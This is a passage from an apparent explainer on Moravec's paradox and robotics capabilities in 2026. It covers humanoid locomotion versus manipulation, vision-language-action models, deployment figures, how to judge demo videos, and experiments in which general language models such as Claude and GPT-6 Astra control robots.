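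Some of Narayanan's evidence is historical. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, sharply improved object recognition. The main ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but researchers had not yet thought of running them on graphics chips.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, blamed the difficulty of vision on slow computers. In 1978, his laboratory's machine took seconds just to touch every point in a single image, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Faster chips did turn out to be essential. But he had misjudged which method would work, listing neural networks in 1991 among the well-publicised fads that produced simple demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems. Faster chips were also not enough for everything. Erdil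 estimates that a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, has about the raw processing power of a brain, yet robots still fumble with objects.

Narayanan also argues that reasoning was easy for computers only in closed domains, such as chess, where a complete set of rules defines the problem. Reasoning programs of the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks but made mistakes on real-world problems, which take common sense. Moravec knew this. He complained in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he grouped common sense with perception and movement as things computers did very badly.

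Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it, and he calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. Results from 2026 are strong evidence against this, at least within mathematics, since models that had never controlled a body solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The models did learn from text written by people with bodies, so they may have picked up some of the older knowledge from it.

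He also suggested that AI may be limited wherever it can't get quick and accurate feedback, as with legal arguments, and this suggestion has held up better. Models have advanced most where a program can check their answers, even in a field as open-ended as research mathematics.

### Legs before hands

Perception and mobility, the two skills Moravec named as hard, have both improved a lot. Newman (2026) writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that computer vision has made "incredible strides", but he considers picking out an object in a crowded scene and working out where to grasp it unsolved.

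Progress in locomotion has been easier to see. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Another robot jumped 2.88 metres from a standing start, compared with a best of 0.95 metres a year earlier (Live Science, *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, 2026). Most modern humanoids walk using controllers trained in simulation, as the roboticist Joydeep Biswas explained in a discussion published by AIhub (2026). Moravec had predicted that robots of the 2020s would rehearse in simulation before acting, though his example was cooking beef stroganoff.

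Even Narayanan's soccer example is becoming outdated. Biswas said that 55 humanoid teams took part in RoboCup 2026, an international robot soccer competition. RoboCup's trustees play against the robots every year, in a match that was once trivial for the humans but is becoming less easy.

Robot hands lag behind robot legs. Scott Walter, who researches robotics for an investment fund, told Live Science that locomotion was "mostly solved" but that a dexterous and robust hand was still elusive. The builders of the record-breaking sprinters left off the hands to save weight, and the robots couldn't stop without crashing. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, wrote after the Games that a humanoid that could make a cup of tea in your own kitchen was still science fiction.

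This order counts against the evolutionary argument. In Moravec's 1998 timeline, our ancestors were lizardlike about 270 million years ago and monkeylike about 50 million years ago, so legs are much older than hands that can grasp. If older skills were harder to build, robots should have mastered hands first. Walking on two legs is more recent than grasping, so a defender could argue that two-legged robots fit the pattern, but four-legged robots came earlier still. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol recalled in the AIhub discussion that robot dogs filled the exhibition floors at robotics conferences before humanoids and hands did.

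Sprinting is also a problem for Erdil's comparison of the best people with the median. The fastest human is perhaps twice as fast as an ordinary healthy adult, a small gap compared with the tenfold ones he considers plausible in mathematical research. By that measure, robots should have taken a long time to outrun people. Erdil could fairly answer that evolution refined human legs for much more than running in a straight line, and that a robot that crashes when it tries to stop hasn't matched them.

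### Backflips and door handles

Physical skills show a similar reversal. Few people can do a backflip and nearly everyone can open a door, but humanoid robots learned to do backflips while they still had trouble opening doors. At a conference in December 2025, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, showed a video of one of its robots skipping down a sidewalk. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) quotes him as saying that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything". The same is largely true of a backflip, which *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes as controlling one's own body in free space, a physics problem that computers have been good at for decades.

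Much of what makes a backflip hard for a person, such as weak legs and the fear of landing on one's head, doesn't apply to a robot. Its builders know its weight, limb lengths and motor strength, and they can choose a flat floor. They can let it practise in simulation as often as they like, and a program can easily tell whether it landed on its feet.

Opening a door is hard for a robot. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of household challenges for robots, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that the robot has to grasp and twist the handle quite hard, but its hand tends to slip off if it pulls hard in any direction other than the arc of the door. It also has to move the rest of its body. He rates a self-closing door that opens towards the robot as the hardest, because the robot must either block it with a second limb or get through before it shuts. A robot can't detect how stiff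 a particular latch or spring is until it pushes against it, so it has to correct its movements as it goes.

Pathak groups climbing stairs with picking up a bottle because in both cases a person continuously uses vision to correct the movement. Climbing stairs involves touching only the ground, so the dividing line doesn't run exactly between legs and hands.

Door handles are already becoming a dated example. By mid-October 2025, a robot from IHMC Robotics had opened a door with a round knob and gone through it in 18 seconds. In December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed a robot getting through a self-closing door with a lever handle. The company's robots completed 11 of Holson's 15 challenges, though they succeeded only about half the time on average.

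Holson had expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had thought turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The robots did both with cameras alone. The cameras showed the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the company gave the robots more demonstrations. He added that a different table, lighting or sock might still make them fail.

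### Does the paradox predict anything?

The effort a task takes a person is poor evidence of how hard it will be to automate. This part of Moravec's paradox holds up, but it is only a warning, and it would be true even if the two were unrelated. A more specific claim also holds up. Among the things people do without thinking, machines have been slowest to master those that require constant adjustment to unfamiliar objects.

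This claim does predict the order in which robots will master some tasks. Walter thinks someone may attempt the human decathlon record with a robot next year. A decathlon includes throwing and vaulting, but a team can practise with the same javelin and pole as often as it likes. So a robot should break that record before one can reliably make tea in a kitchen it has never seen, and if the tea came first, that would be evidence against the claim. But the prediction depends only on how much the task varies and how well a robot can rehearse it, not on how old the skill is or how easy people find it.

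The claim doesn't help predict when machines will master these tasks. Moravec expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, but by 1998 he had conceded that household robots were the big exception to his successful forecasts. Holson was too pessimistic, and has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. Narayanan worries that calling robotics a hard problem gives people false comfort, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in computer vision. Erdil's version of the evolutionary argument allows for such a breakthrough, since a better learning method, or enough data to make up for a worse one, could close the gap without taking a billion years.

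## What can robots do without human help in 2026?

Most industrial robots follow either a script or a person's remote commands. A welding arm in a car factory, for example, makes the same movement on thousands of frames. An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without human control. In 2026 such robots drive passengers, deliver meals and pick goods in warehouses. They are much less reliable at housework and assembly, especially with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar rooms.

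### How a vision-language-action model works

Many robots that attempt difficult manipulation run on VLAs. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 VLA from Physical Intelligence, the company whose robots took on Holson's household challenges. The model has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

The company started with the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, a vision-and-language model. It can connect the words "open the drawer" with a picture of a drawer, but it has not been trained to move a robot arm.

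The next step was to train it on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed (camera images and the positions of its joints) with the commands that moved it. Many recordings come from people demonstrating a task, and others from earlier models' attempts, including failed ones. Let o stand for the recent images and joint positions, c for the instruction, and a for the next 50 commands in the recording. Training adjusts the network to raise the average, over all the recordings, of

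log π(a | o, c)

where π(a | o, c) is the probability that the network assigns to those commands. In other words, the network learns to produce the movement that came next in the recording. In practice the training uses an approximation to this formula.

A smaller network with 860 million parameters, called the action expert, produces the movements. It uses the larger network's internal activity, starts from 50 random commands and refines them in five passes into a smooth motion. This method helps because there are often several good ways to move. If some recordings show a gripper passing to the left of a glass and others to the right, a network that learned the average would steer the gripper into the glass.

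Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each batch of 50 covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, then switches to a new batch based on newer images. This lets it adjust when a sleeve slips. Ai and colleagues also simulated delays of up to 0.24 seconds during training, so that the arm moves smoothly while the network computes.

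An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" is too vague to determine what a robot's arm should do in the next half second, so another network with the same design breaks it into steps, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then produce a picture of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later if the step goes well, and the VLA uses this picture as a target.

The recordings also carry labels for speed, mistakes and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. The labels let the company train on poor attempts without making the robot clumsy. Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their recordings, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, but those trained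 without labels could get worse.

Other companies have different starting points. 1X derives movements from a model that generates video, and Skild AI trains in simulation on many kinds of robot body. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes all of these methods as bets that broad training produces better robots than starting afresh for each task. It cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. After some further training on each task, a broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

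### Fourteen tasks on a five-level scale

*Where Autonomy Works* is Epoch AI's February 2026 assessment of robots. For each of 14 tasks, Rivière and Denain looked for the best autonomous robot of any shape and graded what it could do.

| Level in February 2026 | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
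| Pilot | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task works fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills work, but under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
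| Early research | Only fragments of the task work | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks had reached real use. For example, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had made 72 flights on Mars, where it had to fly itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Only one of the 11 object-handling tasks had reached real use, and no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen.

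Rivière and Denain say the divide exists because navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. A robot that only travels also doesn't have to grip or press objects, and the skills it learns in simulation carry over more reliably to the real world.

They consider transferring skills to new objects and places the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations showed a robot trained for one task in one setting, and they advise assuming that a skill doesn't carry over unless someone has shown that it does. This matters less in a warehouse, whose owner can arrange the building around the robot, than in a home, where few people would want to retrain a robot every time they bought new pans.

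Each grade in the table reflects the best robot for that task, so the table describes the capabilities of robotics as a whole. An ordinary adult could do nearly everything on the list, but no single robot comes close. Some grades are also generous. For example, no robot had shown every skill needed to carry a person through a building. WHILL's autonomous wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport, though perhaps along fixed routes, and the evidence for opening doors came from other robots.

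### Driving and delivery

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are common, but they do very little. Driving is the most widely deployed of the more demanding physical skills. Rivière and Denain didn't grade it, but they describe self-driving cars as widely deployed and robotaxis as the best-known case of autonomous navigation. Caterpillar, Komatsu and other manufacturers have also supplied thousands of self-driving trucks to remote mines.

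Robots that navigate in public are still restricted to particular areas, and people sometimes monitor them, so a car with nobody at the wheel may still have human help. Wheeled robots that deliver restaurant meals travel at about 7 km/h and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

A driving mistake can kill someone, but a car can usually drift 10 cm within its lane without consequence, and it does its job without touching anything except the road. Roads also have lane markings, signs and maps, which kitchens lack.

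### Picking and folding

Warehouse picking is the most mature manipulation skill in the assessment. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, takes items from storage and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of Skittles. It works at close to human speed in an area closed to people, and it calls for help in the rare cases it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

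Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. In a warehouse that handles 10,000 items a day, 99% reliability means 100 failures a day and 99.9% means 10. Interviews are weaker evidence than a published count, but customers' continued use of the robots suggests that failures are rare enough to tolerate.

Folding is further behind, except when the items are all alike. At the time of the assessment, Dyna Robotics had the best evidence of sustained work. One of its systems folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention and succeeded 99.4% of the time, with about five failures. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. That looks too high, because the robot averaged one napkin about every 100 seconds, so a person would have to take about a minute per napkin, and few people are that slow. Dyna's robot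 also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them met the quality standard.

Clothes are harder for robots to fold. Physical Intelligence reported a 95% success rate on T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on more difficult items such as jeans. Its robots took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to fold a T-shirt that started inside out.

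Dyna has since changed how it trains its models. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model it first trained on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint.

### From the Robot Olympics to unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence attempted Holson's challenges in December 2025, in the "Robot Olympics". It trained its existing model further on each task, using under nine hours of recordings for most of them. The robots completed the task in 52% of attempts on average. Average progress was 72%, so many of the failed attempts got well into the task.

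The company also gave the same task recordings to an ordinary vision-and-language model that had no earlier robot training. The model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. General knowledge of images and text was therefore not enough, even with several hours of practice recordings. But the test used a standard 2025 model, so it doesn't show what the largest models of late 2026 could do with the same recordings.

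Some failures had nothing to do with the model. The company didn't attempt to turn a dress shirt the right way out because the robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Another robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke Holson's rules.

π0.7, released four months later, didn't need separate training for each task. It closely matched Physical Intelligence's specialised models at several of the Olympic tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich and getting through a door. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60–80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot.

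In the most informative test, π0.7 had to fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The company had recordings of a much smaller robot folding laundry, but none of these arms doing it. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, who knew the smaller robot well but had never folded a shirt with the larger arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Many of π0.7's failures may therefore come from the arms and grippers rather than the model, though the people would probably have improved with practice.

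π0.7 struggled more with a long task that it hadn't practised. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes what happened when someone simply told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It managed part of the task after a few false starts, but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train the network that chooses the steps, and the robot could do the task by itself, about as well as with a live coach. Nobody had steered its arms through the task.

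It is hard to say how new this task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related data from a public collection. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large and varied for them to be certain which tasks are unseen.

π0.7 can also take a full trash bag out of a bin and replace it. In February, Rivière and Denain had found no robot that could remove the bag from an indoor bin. Their version of the task also includes closing the bag and carrying it to an outdoor bin without spilling anything.

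In September, the humanoid robot maker Figure announced that robots running its Helix 2.5 model had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Robots running a version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%.

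Evidence like this was scarce in February, although it comes from the company selling the robot. It also shows that home robots still have far to go. Rivière and Denain estimated that a general-purpose robot would find a large consumer market, even at around $20,000, if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. At 56%, it would leave the job unfinished almost half the time.

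*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer Google DeepMind model in November, describing it as the company's most capable VLA, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. A robot's performance can depend heavily on the conditions it starts in. One of DeepMind's earlier robots tied shoelaces in 70% of attempts at an easy version of the task, but in only 40% when the starting position was messy, even with 3,000 demonstrations of the messy version and 2,000 of the easy one.

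Cooking robots have reached customers, but in purpose-built kitchens. At a trade fair in November, a robotic arm stir-fried chicken in a nine-square-metre glass kitchen. *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, an article by 古月 (2026) for the business site Caijing, reports the developer's claim that a first robot restaurant is already open in the Chinese city of Jiaxing and sells set meals for 15 to 18 yuan. Epoch's much broader cooking task requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each.

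### Robots shipped and robots at work

Humanoid robots are selling quickly, but few go to factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. Over 60% were for entertainment, research or data production, and about 19% were for service work such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. People often control robots remotely to produce data, so many of the robots used for data production still depend on human help.

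Shipments are also a poor measure of ability. According to figures from the research firm Omdia, reported by Fortune (2026), the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000 of the more than 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025. Figure, whose robots did the trials in 30 homes, shipped a few hundred at most.

In contrast, TechNode (2026), citing the Chinese site IT Home, puts shipments in the same half-year at about 19,100, with more than 70% for industrial and commercial uses. The two counts probably define their categories differently. Counterpoint notes that one of AgiBot's models is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots as entertainers, and a robot hired to dance at a shopping centre could count as commercial.

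Older kinds of robot still do most of the automated work in factories. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the country made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, and 556,000 industrial robots. Most industrial robots in Chinese factories stay in one place and do a single job. MERICS also reports that humanoids there are "only half as efficient as humans". 古月 reports that one manufacturer's robots produce 50% to 70% as much as a person in the same time.

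Some humanoid robots work in factories. In July, Figure's robots began sorting parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *BMW запустила гуманоидных роботов Figure 03 в производстве*. At a Xiaomi workstation where robots load self-tapping nuts, the success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in three months, according to 古月. Despite this fast progress, one operation in 50 still fails, which leaves someone with many failures to fix.

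A robot with wheels is often more practical than one with legs. Joydeep Biswas, the roboticist who described this year's RoboCup, told AIhub that humanoids are rarely the right choice for an application. A wheeled robot moving a block from one place to another mostly has to plan positions, because its base is stable. A humanoid also has to control forces and speeds so that it doesn't fall over. 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026) describes the R-noid, a commercial robot with a humanlike upper body on wheels. By June its maker, Robot.com, had placed nearly 40 with about a dozen customers. One of them loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York.

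Even robots that end up working alone need a lot of human effort first. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies train its models for their own machines. In Utah, a wheel loader running one of these models fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab. The robot maker Almond got its robot to smooth metal parts after four days of repeated training. Each job has its own difficulties, such as an ingredient that won't stay in a scoop, but the companies solve them the same way. They train a model on recorded demonstrations, watch where the robot goes wrong, and record new demonstrations that target those mistakes.

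It isn't yet clear how much customers will pay for this. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Physical Intelligence had no revenue while it was discussing raising money at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Its rival Skild AI says it now has sales at a rate of more than $100 million a year.

### Why demonstration videos are weak evidence

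Most people have seen these robots only in videos, which can make a robot look far more capable than it is. Newman warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. If a robot succeeds in 5% of attempts, a team that films 50 attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of recording at least one success.

An honest, uncut video is better evidence, but it is usually too short to show that a robot is reliable. A robot that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds more than 99% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row.

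Several questions help in judging a video:

- Is a person steering the robot? 1X showed its humanoid Neo watering plants, but Rivière and Denain thought that the robot did not appear to be acting autonomously.
- How many attempts were there, and does the video have cuts? Figure once released an uncut hour of a robot sorting packages. It supported the company's claim of 95% accuracy, but it also revealed that the robot was about four times slower than an average worker.
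- How fast is the playback? Companies often speed up footage of robots tidying bedrooms, by as much as ten times.
- What did people do off camera, or between the robot's movements? When a robot at Berkeley helped to build a shelf, a person did all the screwing and the last plank had special handles. Chefs had already peeled and cut the ingredients for a cooking robot called Zippy.
- Has the robot practised with these very objects? Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock.
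- What happens when something goes wrong? In The Conversation, Fung recommends asking whether the robot can notice and correct its own mistakes, and how long it can work before someone has to step in.

Public competitions make it harder to hide failures. The World Humanoid Robot Games in August included the sprints and tasks based on work in factories, restaurants and emergencies. Newman saw impressive feats and many spectacular failures in the few videos he watched. But teams can prepare for events they know about in advance, so the results are weaker evidence of how a robot would cope with a surprise.

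*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena, in which developers submit policies for others to test on real robots. The results give each policy an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Because many people contribute the tasks, developers can't easily tune a policy to the test. A tournament also needs fewer trials than a full evaluation of every policy, which matters because trials with real robots are expensive. An Elo rating only ranks policies against each other, though, so the top one could still fail too often to be useful.

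## What happens when a general language model controls a robot?

In April 2022, Google released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps and other software moved the robot. The next year, Google made RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), by further training a vision-and-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

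Researchers have since tried connecting general language models to robots without the further training. This is the most direct test of transfer. Such a model has learned mostly from text, images and code. Any skill it has with a robot must come from that learning, from software built into the robot, or from robot data that the model's developer added to its training. The main difficulty in interpreting the experiments is telling these sources apart.

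### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic gave eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. It divided them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use its model Claude (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Both teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and write a program for steering it. Finally, they had to program the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

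The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, which is difficult because there are several ways to do it and some of the advice online is wrong. The other team believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and eventually got a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude wrote its steering program faster, but the program showed only occasional still images, while the other team's showed live video.

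By the end of the day, the robot programmed with Claude's help could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back. It had also nearly hit the other team, because someone had set it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when that team's table was less than five metres away.

An experiment with two teams over one day is too small to measure how large Claude's advantage is. The participants also use Claude every day, so working without it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. Claude sped up digital work the most, such as finding the right way to connect to the robot and getting data from its sensors.

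Anthropic had checked beforehand whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported on a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming tasks without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

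But Opus 4.7 couldn't fetch the ball either. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed this with some practice. They could see the ball roll off course, work out how their last command had caused it, and nudge more gently. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot was capable of it.

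The nineteenfold speed-up applies to robot-related work done on a computer. None of the timed tasks required the model to work out how to move the legs. Ilie and colleagues say Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they attribute the progress to general scaling. If they are right, skill did transfer, but mostly from one kind of programming to another.

### Four ways to control the same robot

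In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested the physical side more thoroughly. They gave 12 models from five companies a range of mostly simulated robots, and varied the control interface as well as the model. There were four interfaces:

- In direct control, the model chooses the next motor forces, or the next small movement of a gripper, then gets new sensor readings and chooses again.
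- In programmatic control, the model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands, and the program runs the robot.
- In reinforcement learning supervision, the model designs the training for a new policy, including the reward that tells the policy when it is doing well. The policy then learns by trial and error in simulation.
- In policy control, the model gives high-level commands, such as a walking speed and direction, to a policy that someone has already trained.

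Berman and colleagues averaged the results from almost every robot and task in the suite into a composite score. Claude Opus 4, the weakest of the models, scored 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest, scored 0.389. The scores show that the newer models were better overall, but 0.389 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview succeeded 39% of the time, because the composite combines tasks as different as balancing a pendulum and moving plates.

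Some of the improvement came from models learning during a test. To check that the models weren't relying on remembered solutions to classic problems, Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game in which the model uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. Most models, old and new, did badly on their first attempts. The newer ones did better than the older ones on later attempts because they were better at changing their approach after a failure.

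Legged robots were harder to control. Several models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough to demonstrate stable balance. The hardest was the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. No model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position, even though the researchers paused the simulation whenever a model was choosing its next action. In real time, the robot would have fallen over before the model responded.

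A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so it is a fairer test of manipulation. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with instructions such as "put the plate on the stove". The models received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and they commanded the gripper one movement at a time. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. But newer models got further before failing. For example, Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4.

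Success rates rose sharply when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But every language model still did worse on the 40 standard tasks than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview did worse than the weaker Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it often overrode proposals that would have worked.

Berman and colleagues then devised three tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. The stronger language models helped on these tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts. The exact rates are uncertain because each model made only 36 attempts, but the pattern makes sense because a general model has little to add when the policy was trained on the task, and more when the task is new.

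### Knowing where things are

Much of the trouble in July came from poor spatial information. Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on the gripper's camera image to identify an object and get its distance. With the cursor, the model's success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which show the distance to everything in view, made little difference. A single relevant distance evidently helped the models more than a picture containing thousands of them.

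In a set of 11 navigation tasks, the models steered a four-legged robot through a pretrained walking policy. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100. Every model did better when it received a compass reading with the camera image, and without one, the models tended to lose track of where the robot was. Practice didn't always fix this. After seeing one example, Mythos Preview could plan the whole route for a simple L-shaped course in advance, but it failed on a longer course even after 20 practice runs.

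The researchers also asked several models to walk a physical robot dog once around the office corridors using its camera, and every model failed. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, while others turned too far and went back the way they had come. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table marked with a blue X, but it saw the table's reflection in a glass door and ran the robot at the door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 identified a small trash can ahead but wrongly judged that it was out of the way, and the robot dragged it along for a couple of metres.

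The models could name what the camera showed but couldn't reliably work out where those things were relative to the robot. The walking policy handled the motors and balance, so these mistakes have little to do with either. A person who gives good directions in writing would rarely make the same mistakes in a corridor.

### GPT-6 Astra gets an arm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch examples included detailed 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and people began to wonder whether a model with such good spatial skills could control a robot. The following week, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt the painting was very good, and his video spread widely.

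Other people soon ran repeated trials, which are stronger evidence than one painting. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. In the same kind of test, it fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Even with so few attempts, the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The block can land anywhere in the bowl, but the puzzle piece has to line up with the recess, and a slight misjudgement leaves it stuck on the edge.

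Astra looked at the camera images and chose where the gripper should go. Ordinary software then calculated the joint angles, so Astra didn't control the arm's motors itself. Even so, this was a big change from earlier general models. In Physical Intelligence's test nine months earlier, an ordinary vision-and-language model had completed none of the Robot Olympics tasks, even after further training on recordings of them.

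Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot policies, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and a newer version of MolmoAct. One early evaluation there was titled *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), and Williams found that many roboticists were also surprised. Haoxiang You, a PhD student at Yale, told him that Astra had "kind of shocked people" but was "not very useful" yet. π0.5 wasn't the strongest possible comparison, since Physical Intelligence had released π0.7 in April.

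The robotics company Galbot tested Astra more widely, on simulated grippers, multi-fingered hands, wheeled robots and humanoids. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra did best at navigation, following 92% of a set of route instructions correctly. Astra also found the requested object in 82% of searches, though it took long detours. In manipulation, it did best when paired with π0.5, a trained policy. Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the gripper into a good starting position, then π0.5 handled the part that involved contact. Together they succeeded 48% of the time on a subset of RoboDojo's tasks. When Astra controlled a robot hand's fingers itself to move an object within the hand, it had trouble coordinating where they touched the object.

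On 30 humanoid tasks, Astra beat the comparison methods on 13, again with pretrained policies controlling the body. Galbot also had to pause the simulation while Astra generated each response. A 30-second run took 250 requests to the model at about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours in total.

Another popular demonstration suggested that Astra could learn by watching. A researcher at Carnegie Mellon gave the model a video of a person doing a task, and it controlled an arm through the same task on the first try. A more careful test found less benefit. *VICTR* (2026), a November paper on teaching VLAs by example, includes a pilot study in which Astra controlled two arms with either ten demonstrations of the task or none. It put a square onto a peg in 20% of attempts either way, and it never completed a sorting task. The demonstrations increased its average progress on the peg task from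 40% to 50%, but they helped Astra less than π0.5. The paper suggests that practice might help Astra more than other people's examples, provided it finds out whether each attempt succeeded.

### Treating the robot as a software project

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote special software to connect the model to the robot, and it is hard to tell how much of the success came from that software. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried to use as little of it as possible. They gave a coding agent a folder of documentation, a few basic tools and access to ROS 2, the standard software engineers use to read a robot's sensors and send it commands. In the prompt, they told the agent that it was on a robot's onboard computer, gave it the task, and asked it to survey the machine and keep working until the task was physically done.

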